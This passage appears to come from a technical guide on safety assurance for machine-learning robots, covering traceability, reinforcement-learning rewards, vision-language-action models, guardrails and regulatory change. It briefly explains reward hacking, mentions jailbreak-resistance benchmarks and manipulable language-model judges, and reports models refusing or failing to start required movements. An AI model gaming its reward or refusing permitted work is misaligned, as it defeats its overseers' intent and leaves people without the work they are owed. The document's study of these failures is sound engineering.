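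For now, the best use of interpretability is to suggest tests. If it leads the team to suspect that the detector relies on vests to recognize workers, they can photograph workers without vests and count how many the detector misses. The safety case can then cite that count, which an assessor can check without trusting the interpretability method.

### Testing the trace itself

A chain can look complete because someone filled in every cell of a table. A few exercises show whether the links do any work.

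One way to test traceability is to remove a data requirement and see what else changes. For example, a team can delete the rule that at least a quarter of the people in the training images kneel or lie down, working on a copy of the project's documents. A check on the dataset should then lose its justification, and a claim in the safety case should lose part of its support. If nothing changes, either the rule was unnecessary or nobody was checking it.

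In a more expensive version, the developers remove the kneeling people from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. The score for kneeling people should fall. Because training involves chance, they should do this several times before drawing a conclusion. If the score stays the same, the model may have learned to find kneeling people from other images, which would be good news. Or the test may be unable to detect the failure, perhaps because most of the people labelled "kneeling" in the test images are only bending slightly. Looking through a sample of those images should show which explanation is right.

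The exercise also works on model requirements. If SMIRK's developers dropped the requirement on sequences of five images, they could accept a detector that misses 7% of images at random, because it could still meet the remaining limit on misses.

A team can also pick a test and ask which hazard it addresses. SMIRK's limit of 50 centimetres on position errors guards against two hazards. A larger error could place a pedestrian standing beside the road in front of the car, which leads to ghost braking, or do the reverse, which leads to a missed pedestrian. The warehouse team may find that nobody can name a hazard addressed by the detector's average score over people, cartons and trolleys. They can keep that test for comparing models, but it shouldn't appear in the safety case as evidence that the robot won't hit anyone.

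An assessor can also choose one missed image from the test results and ask which camera took it, who labelled it, which condition it represents, and what the team decided about the miss. The assessor will usually learn more about the records from tracing ten randomly chosen images than from a presentation by the people who keep them.

For the last check, someone reads the checksum of the model on a working robot in the aisle and compares it with the one in the test report. If the two differ, the report describes a different detector from the one the robot is running.

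## Robots run by a single learned policy

A policy is a function that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot observes. Some robots use a single learned policy instead of the warehouse robot's separate detector, tracker and planner. The policy takes in camera images, and perhaps a spoken instruction, and outputs movements. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes the same design for cars, in which one network turns camera pixels directly into a driving command. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, fits this design badly because it allocates requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list.

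### Where refinement stops

The warehouse robot must slow to 1 metre per second whenever someone is within 6 metres ahead. In the original design, perception had to report the person and the planner had to reduce the speed. With a single policy, no component reports people, so the team can't assign the perception requirement to one. The team can still write separate requirements for the camera, the motors and the brakes. But the policy's requirement becomes "when a person is within 6 metres ahead, command a speed of at most 1 metre per second", which is almost the same as the requirement on the whole robot.

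Testing gets harder as a result. The policy doesn't output bounding boxes, so testers can't calculate its recall and have to watch whether the robot slows down for a kneeling worker. If it doesn't, they can't easily tell whether the policy failed to detect the worker or detected them and drove on. They also can't simply replay old recordings, as they could with a new detector, because a new policy moves the robot differently and so changes the images it receives. Each version has to be tested in new encounters, simulated or real.

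A team can also divide the safety argument by phase. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) does this for an end-to-end self-driving car, with separate phases for requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. It records possible counterarguments to each claim. This structure organizes the evidence, but the model still has to satisfy the same demanding requirement.

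### Reinforcement learning and AMLAS-RL

Developers can train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and the training program calculates a number called the reward after each action. The program then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Developers don't have to label the right action for each situation, which is useful when they don't know what it is.

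*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning.

| Stage | What changes from AMLAS |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | The policy's requirements overlap with those of the whole system |
| 3. Data | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
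| 4. Learning | Developers design a reward function and record it in the development log |
| 5. Verification | Little, but the tests must look beyond the reward, especially at potentially unsafe situations |
| 6. Deployment | The log of erroneous behaviour covers sequences of states, because one action may not explain a failure |

The four data properties still apply in stage 3, mostly to the simulator. It must reproduce the real machine's motion accurately, cover the operating domain, and give the policy inputs like those it will receive in use. The training plan provides balance by making the policy explore widely and revisit situations where necessary.

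The overlap in stage 2 arises because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. Turning left may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the robot does next, so engineers have to judge whole sequences of actions, which make up the robot's behaviour. The overlap is smaller if the policy controls less. For example, a policy that only steers a car inherits fewer of the car's requirements than one that also brakes.

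The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It receives 48 distance readings, sets the speed of each wheel, and must reach a goal before its energy runs out. The way to the goal has one obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. Since the policy controls the whole vehicle, the team passed the vehicle's three safety requirements to the developers unchanged.

| Requirement | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
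|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the random tests, so a team that had run only those would have accepted it. But it failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to revise the plans.

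Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The limit of 20 timesteps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with the average across missions. If a third of the missions spent 47 timesteps in the zones and the rest spent none, the average would still be below 16. With 500 missions, a measured success rate of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 65%.

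### Why a reward function is not a safety requirement

The vehicle's reward at each timestep is

reward = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − cost

where β is a scaling factor and the cost is 0.1 inside an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The limit of 20 timesteps appears nowhere in this formula, so the twenty-first timestep in a zone costs no more than the first. The 10% limit on collisions and the energy supply are missing too.

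Training can therefore favour a policy that breaks a requirement over one that meets them all. Suppose one policy drives close to the obstacle and hits it in 15% of missions, for an average penalty of 1.5. Another meets every requirement by always taking a detour that never hits anything but spends 18 timesteps in the unsafe zones, for a penalty of 1.8. If they make equal progress otherwise, the first policy earns more reward despite breaking the collision limit.

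A penalty of 100 would reverse that choice. But enough progress can outweigh any finite penalty, and a very large one may produce a robot that hardly moves. Developers can instead score unsafe behaviour separately and maximise the reward while keeping that score within a limit, which is called a constrained Markov decision process. This is closer to a safety target, but the limit usually applies to the average score, so a robot can meet it despite a few very bad missions.

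A policy can also collect a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine that their vehicle learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The reward doesn't penalise this, and none of the three requirements forbids it. Odd behaviour in training can reveal a gap in the requirements as well as a badly chosen proxy in the reward.

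The formulas need checking. The published reward gives both penalties a minus sign and then subtracts them, so hitting the obstacle would add 10 to the vehicle's reward. In the formulas for the model checker, the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle" are swapped, so the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that both are misprints and that the software ran the intended versions. An assessor should still compare the reward in the documents with the reward in the code, and should never accept a high total reward as evidence of safety.

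### Vision-language-action models and language-model planners

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single policy that also takes instructions in words. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the inputs are text, images and readings from the robot's own body, and the outputs are actions expressed as numbers. Developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on robot data.

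A language-model planner works at a higher level. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen", which a planner turns into a series of skills such as moving to a place and grabbing an object. A VLA or an ordinary program then carries out each skill. The plan is one boundary where engineers can write requirements, though it contains sentences or function calls instead of measured positions.

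Spoken instructions make the top-level requirements harder to write, because users choose the tasks after the engineers have finished. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that a user who says "clean the kitchen" expects, without saying so, that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. Each new instruction therefore brings expectations that aren't written down at any tier of the requirements.

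### How widely robots use them

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company tested it with Mercedes-Benz on a humanoid robot that picked and packed parts. A separate reasoning model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the hands and arms, and 96% of operations succeeded. The success rate doesn't distinguish between dropping a part and hitting a technician.

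SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoid robots use this pairing of a planner with a VLA. Such robots are still the exception across robotics as a whole. In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots follow narrow, repetitive sequences that people have programmed or control remotely. Developers could then freely use Google DeepMind's planner, but only early-access partners could use its VLAs. None of these announcements gives the number of robots in regular service.

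### What developers publish about safety

Google DeepMind's model cards describe what the company tested, but they don't provide requirements that a robot builder can rely on. For On-Device 2, the company tracked collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions on particular robots, but the card gives no collision rate or limit. The tests mainly covered standing robots with two arms, and the company puts the risks of mobile robots outside the tests' scope, which would exclude a warehouse vehicle.

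Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the planner, forbids use in safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Yet Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the same model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. The two statements are consistent if the halt is an extra precaution and another part of the robot performs the safety function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

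The company also publishes safety benchmarks. ASIMOV-Agentic measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA and asks for human help when it is uncertain. ASIMOV-Jailbreak measures resistance to dangerous requests that look like routine tasks. These scores help a builder choose between models, but the builder still has to work out what score a particular hazard requires.

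### Requirements on behaviour in defined scenarios

The most direct way to keep a trace is to test the robot's behaviour in each hazardous scenario. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a humanoid this way, using five rules that a program can check from the logs. One rule limits the speed to 30% of the maximum when a person is less than a metre away. The program classifies each response as correct, overcautious (the model refuses to move), insufficient (it slows, but not enough) or a violation. The warehouse team should also use a separate category for refusals, because a robot that never moves would otherwise pass every collision test.

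These tests check for the harm itself, so they can catch failures anywhere between the camera and the wheels. They leave out scenarios that nobody listed, and they don't show why a policy passed. For example, a policy that slows down for orange vests will pass as long as all the test staff wear them.

Simulated scenarios may also give a false picture of how a model treats people. *LEASH* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near people in simulation. On a physical robot, neither those two models nor Claude Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Argon ever safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed someone a small knife. In many of the trials, the robot didn't begin the required movement. Here the real robot was more cautious than the simulated one, but it would be dangerous if the real robot were less cautious, so the team has to check for that.

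Mathematical analysis can cover some of the inputs that fall between tests. *Testing Between the Test Cases* uses bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network's layers and calculates a range that must contain the output. For the warehouse robot, this might show that the policy keeps to a limit of 1 metre per second in one scene at every brightness between two tested levels. The result would not apply to a scene with a different person in it.

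### Intermediate outputs

Developers can make a policy produce intermediate outputs before its action, such as the positions of people or a plan in words. Testers can score these positions as they would a detector's, which restores part of the missing perception requirement. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes training models to write out their reasoning about the limits of a particular robot body, and an assessor can read this reasoning.

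The intermediate output doesn't show whether the robot's movement depends on it. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it, or act correctly for the wrong reasons. The warehouse team can test this by deleting a person from the intermediate output and checking whether the robot still slows down. If the robot does slow down, the policy is using information from the image that bypasses this output, so high recall on the reported positions is not evidence that the robot will stop.

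Some outputs are also too imprecise for safety use. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is right 57.4% of the time when it judges which fifth of a task the robot has reached. That may be good enough for deciding when to retry a step, but it would be a poor basis for a rule such as "do not open the gripper until the bin is on the shelf".

### Limits around the model

Conventional limits on speed, force and space work the same way around a vision-language-action (VLA) model as around any other component. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, the model's developer recommends putting low-level controllers and hardware safety functions around the model and a reasoning model above it.

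*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help write such limits. The model turns written safety regulations into executable checks, which two parallel channels then run on the robot. The researchers present a prototype as a path towards performance level d, which is not certification. Someone also has to compare each generated check with the regulation, for the reasons that came up in the robot-assisted dressing study.

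The limits cover only the intent that engineers can express in metres, newtons and seconds. For example, a robot that sets a heavy bin on the edge of a high shelf stays within its speed, force and space limits until the bin falls on someone. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists methods that try to cover more of the intent, such as Safety Chip, which checks each proposed action against rules about the order of events and prompts the model for another action if the first would break a rule. Such a rule could require the robot to push a bin fully onto the shelf before letting go, but someone has to think of the rule and write it.

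### Written rules in training

Developers can also train a model to follow a set of rules written in ordinary language, sometimes called a constitution. The rule "Never leave a load where it could fall on someone" would cover the bin on the shelf edge and many cases its writer did not foresee. This is the only one of the four approaches that can give the model the reason for a requirement, in nearly the words people used.

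It provides no limit on how often the model will break the rule. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested on the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated at least 30% of constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025, but newer ones also had trouble in RoboHarm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how three AI policies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled real robot arms in 300 trials of deliberately hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model declining one task.

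Traceability is also weak, because a team can document that a rule went into training but needs behavioural tests to show that it had any effect.

### Are separate components necessary?

Kim and colleagues argue for a safety module separate from the learned model. In their view, safety built into the model improves its typical behaviour but leaves nothing to block a dangerous action when the model makes a mistake. They add that training is weakest on the most important cases because real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures. A separate module can be verified independently, updated when the requirements change, and placed where the model can't bypass it.

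*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that ISO 26262, the car standard, allows engineers to meet a strict requirement with redundant parts that each have a lower integrity level, provided that the parts are independent. A single network has no independent parts, so it would have to meet the strict level alone. That can involve a demand like the 30 million failure-free encounters calculated for the camera-only robot.

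RoboHarm and *LEASH*, which found high hazard rates when general-purpose models controlled robot arms directly, support the claim that current models need external safeguards. They give weaker support to the claim that separate modules can handle every kind of hazard. A force limiter can't detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a module that can will probably be another learned model. Kim and colleagues accept that language-model judges can hallucinate and that attackers can manipulate them.

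The opposing argument is that boundaries between components discard information. The warehouse robot's tracker gives the planner only each person's position and speed. A worker looking at a shelf and a worker turning to step into the aisle may have the same position and speed, so the planner treats them alike. A single policy receives the whole image and could learn to slow down earlier for the second worker. Boundaries also discard evidence of a person's intent, as when Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's movement history each time it reclassified her.

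*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) develops this position for cars. It describes end-to-end learning as a promising way to close the semantic gap between what people want and what they manage to specify, and predicts that circular reasoning will limit current modular assurance. Such circular reasoning could arise on the warehouse robot if perception is reliable enough only at low speed, but the planner chooses the speed on the assumption that perception is reliable. Sinha and colleagues add that there is no clear line between physical safety and common-sense safety, and leave open whether one set of methods could cover both.

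The evidence on this side is also indirect. Uber fixed how its system handled labels and kept the components separate, so the crash shows that a bad boundary between components can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a single policy would have stopped. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* also keeps modules, favouring a hybrid of modular services and end-to-end learning that engineers can still interpret and debug.

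Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying which boundary is meant. A boundary between perception and planning can deprive the robot of information it needs. This is much less of a problem with a boundary around the whole policy, because a safety scanner that stops the motors doesn't restrict what the policy can see. The case for that outer boundary is strong wherever a conventional sensor can detect the hazard, and it doesn't require splitting the policy into parts.

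On the warehouse robot, a single policy could therefore do the driving while the scanner remains responsible for stopping. If the policy also takes over the slowing rule from the detector, the same limit on failures applies to it, and each new version must complete its own 300,000 encounters without a failure. A team that can't run that many can keep the robot at the lower speed or put back a separate detector that it can test on recorded images.

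## Keeping requirements and evidence consistent after a change

The detector on the camera-only warehouse robot misses kneeling people in 9% of images from aisles darker than 150 lux, above the limit of 3.9%. The detector's developers can't change the lighting, the routes or the top speed, so they have to report the problem to the people who can.

### Reporting a limitation upward

ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification, requires such reports. According to Hawkins, developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only some of its possible inputs. They must also document each known weakness and the inputs it affects.

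The specification doesn't cover warehouse robots, but the duty is worth copying. "The detector is weaker in poor light" would give the robot's safety engineers nothing to act on. A more useful report might read:

> Below 150 lux, the detector misses kneeling people in 9% of images, and the limit is 3.9%. This result comes from 1,000 images of about 125 encounters. The problem does not show up in the detector's confidence scores. The robot should stay out of these aisles until the safety engineers have decided what to do.

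### Choosing a response

The safety engineers have four main options, and each needs a different justification.

| Response | What justifies it | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model | The cause is one that training can fix, such as too few images of dim aisles | The datasets, the model version and all its test results |
| Add a component | The new component works where the detector fails, as a laser scanner does in the dark | The allocation, and the argument that the two don't fail together |
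| Restrict operation | The robot can recognise the condition and has something safe to do when it arises | The safe operating concept, and the tests of the restriction |
| Revise the requirement | New information shows that the old limit was stricter than the hazard demands | The calculation behind the limit, and every requirement that uses it |

The team can combine them, for instance by keeping the robot out of dim aisles while it collects more images there.

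### Signs that someone weakened a requirement to match a result

Revising the requirement is the easiest option to carry out. If someone raises the miss-rate limit from 3.9% to 10% a week after the test, the detector passes. But at a miss rate of 9%, an encounter in those aisles is about 130 times as likely to fail as the old limit allowed, even if misses are independent.

A reviewer can look for several signs:

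- The new limit is just above the measured result.
- The requirement changed after the test, but no hazard, assumption or calculation above it did.
- A condition has disappeared, so that "all aisles" has become "typical aisles", or the dim images have left the test set.
- The recorded reason mentions the schedule or what the model can achieve, but not the people in the aisles.

The lane-centring study relaxed its accuracy requirement without giving the figures readers would need to check the reason, which shows how hard such changes can be to judge from outside.

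One test of a change is to give the reason for it to a reviewer who hasn't seen the result. If the team had counted encounters for a month and found four an hour instead of ten, that would be a good reason whatever the detector scored. But under the original calculation, the new count raises the limit only to about 4.6%, so the detector still fails in the dim aisles.

### Four changes to the warehouse robot

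A change to the robot or its surroundings can also invalidate evidence that was sound when the team collected it. Engineers find out what a change affects by starting at the changed item and following its links in both directions.

| Change | Links that break | What probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new images | From the model's requirements to its test results; from the data requirements to the dataset; the confidence threshold | The hazards, the stopping distance and the limit on misses |
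| A different camera | From the data requirements to the images; from pixels to metres; from the model's requirements to its test results | The hazards and the braking tests |
| A top speed of 2 metres per second instead of 1.5 | From the stopping requirement to the detection distance, and from there to the model, data and tests; the injury severity in the hazard record | Most of the hazardous scenarios |
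| Children on the site | From the operating domain to the hazardous scenarios, the definition of "sufficiently safe" and every requirement about people | Measurements of the hardware, such as braking |

Some of these breaks are easy to miss. Suppose at least a quarter of the people in the training images must be kneeling or lying down, and the images show 40,000 people, of whom exactly 10,000 are. If the developers add images of 10,000 people standing up, the share falls to a fifth and the dataset no longer meets the requirement, even though nobody removed an image.

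Replacing the camera doesn't change the model file, so its checksum still matches the test report. But the software estimates distance using a constant of 640, which was set for the old lens. If a wider lens needs a constant of 500 and nobody updates the software, it will estimate that a person 5.4 metres away is 6.9 metres away.

The presence of children affects the most links because it is a change at the top of the requirements hierarchy. The standard walking speed applies only to people aged 14 and over, and children may run at the robot or try to ride on it. The team should go back to the hazard analysis before adding pictures of children to the training set, as the analysis may lead it to keep the robot and the children apart.

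### Recalculating the distance for the faster robot

At 2 metres per second, with the same brakes and the same delay of half a second, the robot needs this much room:

| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, before the brakes take hold | 2 × 0.5 | 1.00 |
| The robot, while braking | 2² ÷ (2 × 1) | 2.00 |
| The person, during the delay and 2 seconds of braking | 1.6 × 2.5 | 4.00 |
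| Error in the person's estimated position | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 7.30 |

The robot must therefore confirm a person by 7.3 metres instead of 5.4. The detector finds people reliably from 8 metres, and the distance between robot and person now shrinks by 36 centimetres between images. That leaves one or two images before the 7.3-metre limit, but the tracker needs three detections, so the robot would confirm people too late even if the detector never missed anyone within 8 metres. To get eight images again, the detector would have to find people from about 10.2 metres, where they look smaller than anyone in the old test range.

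The change also affects the labels. At 5.4 metres, the detector had to misplace a person's feet by almost 2 pixels to make the distance wrong by 0.3 metres, but at 7.3 metres an error of 1 pixel is enough. The data requirement allows the labels to be wrong by 1 pixel, so they are no longer accurate enough to test the detector.

If the faster robot also meets a third more people an hour, the limit on failed encounters falls from 10⁻⁷ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. An engineer who changes one speed setting could easily overlook these effects.

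### Why a better score does not carry old evidence forward

Retraining adjusts the model's weights together, so teaching it to find one group of people can change its answers for another. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Similarly, in the REAL experiments, adjusting a car's detector to miss fewer children made the car brake more often when it didn't need to.

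In this hypothetical example, the retrained detector has the better average.

| Images of people | Number | Old model misses | New model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 9,000 | 270 | 100 |
| Kneeling or lying down | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 200 |

Average recall rises from 0.97 to 0.98, but the miss rate for people close to the ground rises from an acceptable 3% to 10%, well over the limit. If the team had tested only average recall, it would have switched to the more dangerous detector.

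Scoring each group separately would catch this case but not every case. Suppose both models miss 30 of the 1,000 images of people low down. The old model's misses are spread over 30 encounters, and the tracker still confirms everyone. The new model's misses all come from five encounters, six in each, so the robot fails to confirm five people in time. The team should therefore list every image that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, grouped by encounter.

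The old results no longer apply, but the team can still use the recordings by replaying them through the new detector. The exception is any test image used for retraining, since it can no longer serve as an independent test. Developers will want to retrain on the images the old model missed, so if some of those came from the test set, the team needs new ones of the same kind to replace them.

AMLAS also suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while a stable one remains in use. The warehouse robot would keep acting on the old detector's output while software recorded each case where the new detector's output differed. This finds negative flips in real aisles without exposing anyone to them, but it can't reveal a person whom both detectors miss.

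### Monitoring assumptions in service

The deployment stage of AMLAS applies to every update as well as to the first installation. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the key assumptions about the system and its surroundings throughout operation, and to have a safe response ready in case any of them fails. In their example, a car's pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The warehouse robot has no driver, so it would have to stop or leave the aisle by itself.

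They also require monitoring of the model's outputs and internal states for errors, and an "erroneous behaviour log". Developers start the log before deployment with the errors they expect from testing, so that the rest of the system can tolerate them. For example, a tracker can ignore a few missed frames when something briefly hides a pedestrian, because the pedestrian is still there. An error in service that the log didn't predict deserves particular attention, because nobody has designed a response to it.

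For the warehouse robot, the checks might look like this.

| Assumption | Check in service |
|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared | Measure the deceleration at every stop |
| People walk at up to 1.6 metres per second | Review the fastest people the tracker records |
| The robot meets ten people an hour | Count people in a sample of recordings |
| The camera is level and 0.3 metres above the floor | Photograph a mark on the floor at the charger before each shift |

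A person should do the count in the third check, because the detector can't count the people it misses. Hawkins and colleagues also mention statistical checks of whether incoming images resemble the training data. Such a check might flag a new floor covering but could easily miss a new habit of running to the packing stations.

Someone has to be responsible for this work. SACE's safety case claims that the system is safe throughout its operational life, but SACE doesn't cover how to manage safety during operation. AMLAS refers developers to separate guidance on showing that the requirements continue to hold. A team could follow both carefully and still put the system into service without assigning anyone to read the logs.

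### From an incident back to a requirement

The formula D, S ⊨ R gives an investigation its structure. If the robot broke a requirement R, then an assumption in D was false, or the machine did not meet its specification S, or D and S never guaranteed R. R itself may also have been incomplete. Investigators can work through four questions:

1. Did the requirements on the whole robot cover this situation? If not, the gap is in the operating domain, the hazardous scenarios or the safe operating concept.
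2. Was every recorded assumption true at the time? If not, they have found an assumption to correct or enforce.
3. Did every component meet its requirement? If not, they should find out why the tests didn't reveal the fault.
4. If all three answers are yes, which step in the refinement was wrong?

They should answer the first three even after finding one fault, since an accident can have several causes.

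Suppose the original robot, travelling at 1.5 metres per second, hits a worker who was walking towards it. The recordings show that the robot confirmed the worker at 5.6 metres, earlier than required, and that the brakes engaged on time. However, the robot decelerated at only 0.7 metres per second squared because the warehouse had sealed the floor the week before. On that floor, it needs about 6.9 metres to avoid a collision. Retraining the detector would not have fixed the problem, because the cause was the reduced friction. Engineers can follow the links from the friction assumption to find every other requirement that depends on it and every other site with the same floor.

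### When the law requires a new assessment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if it meets all these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
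- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either added guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

A business that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. If the warehouse operator makes one to a robot whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, the operator has to involve an independent assessment body. In the recitals, the European Union exempts repairs and maintenance that don't affect compliance.

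The legal test doesn't match the engineering one. This is how it would probably apply to the four changes:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs a retrained model as planned | No, but its original risk assessment should have covered the update |
| A contractor fits a different camera | Only if the added risk calls for the kind of protection in the definition |
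| The operator raises the top speed | Yes, if the robot now needs a scanner connected to its safety controls |
| Children start visiting the site | No, because nobody has modified the machine |

The change still meets the definition if the operator leaves the scanner out, because the definition depends on what protection the change requires. The presence of children undermines more of the safety argument than any other change, but it doesn't meet the first condition. The operator may still be using the robot outside its intended use, and the team should repeat the analysis however the law classifies the change.

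It is less clear what "foreseen or planned" covers. The recitals refer to software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it first sells the machine. A retraining that it decides on two years later is harder to classify. Official guidance could settle this, but the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded "slow progress" on substantial modification. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by 11 November the European Commission had released four chapters of the guidance, none on substantial modification, and that the text on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. Until the guidance arrives, a manufacturer would be wise to describe its planned retraining, and the limits on it, in the original risk assessment.

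The older Machinery Directive, which remains in force until 20 January 2027, does not address substantial modification, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) acknowledged. In answers published by Orgalim (2023), an industry association, the Commission says that whether a converted product is substantially modified must be judged separately under each law behind the CE mark, such as the one on electromagnetic compatibility.

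The new regulation will also help investigators establish what a robot was running. A machine must be able to show which safety-related software is installed and must collect evidence of changes to it. The log of safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also allow their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and that data must be kept for one year. The version log and the decision data are only for showing the authorities that the machine conforms, so the team should plan its own recordings for investigating incidents.

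The European Union is also moving AI Act requirements into its machinery rules, including duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish guidance on the AI Act's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.
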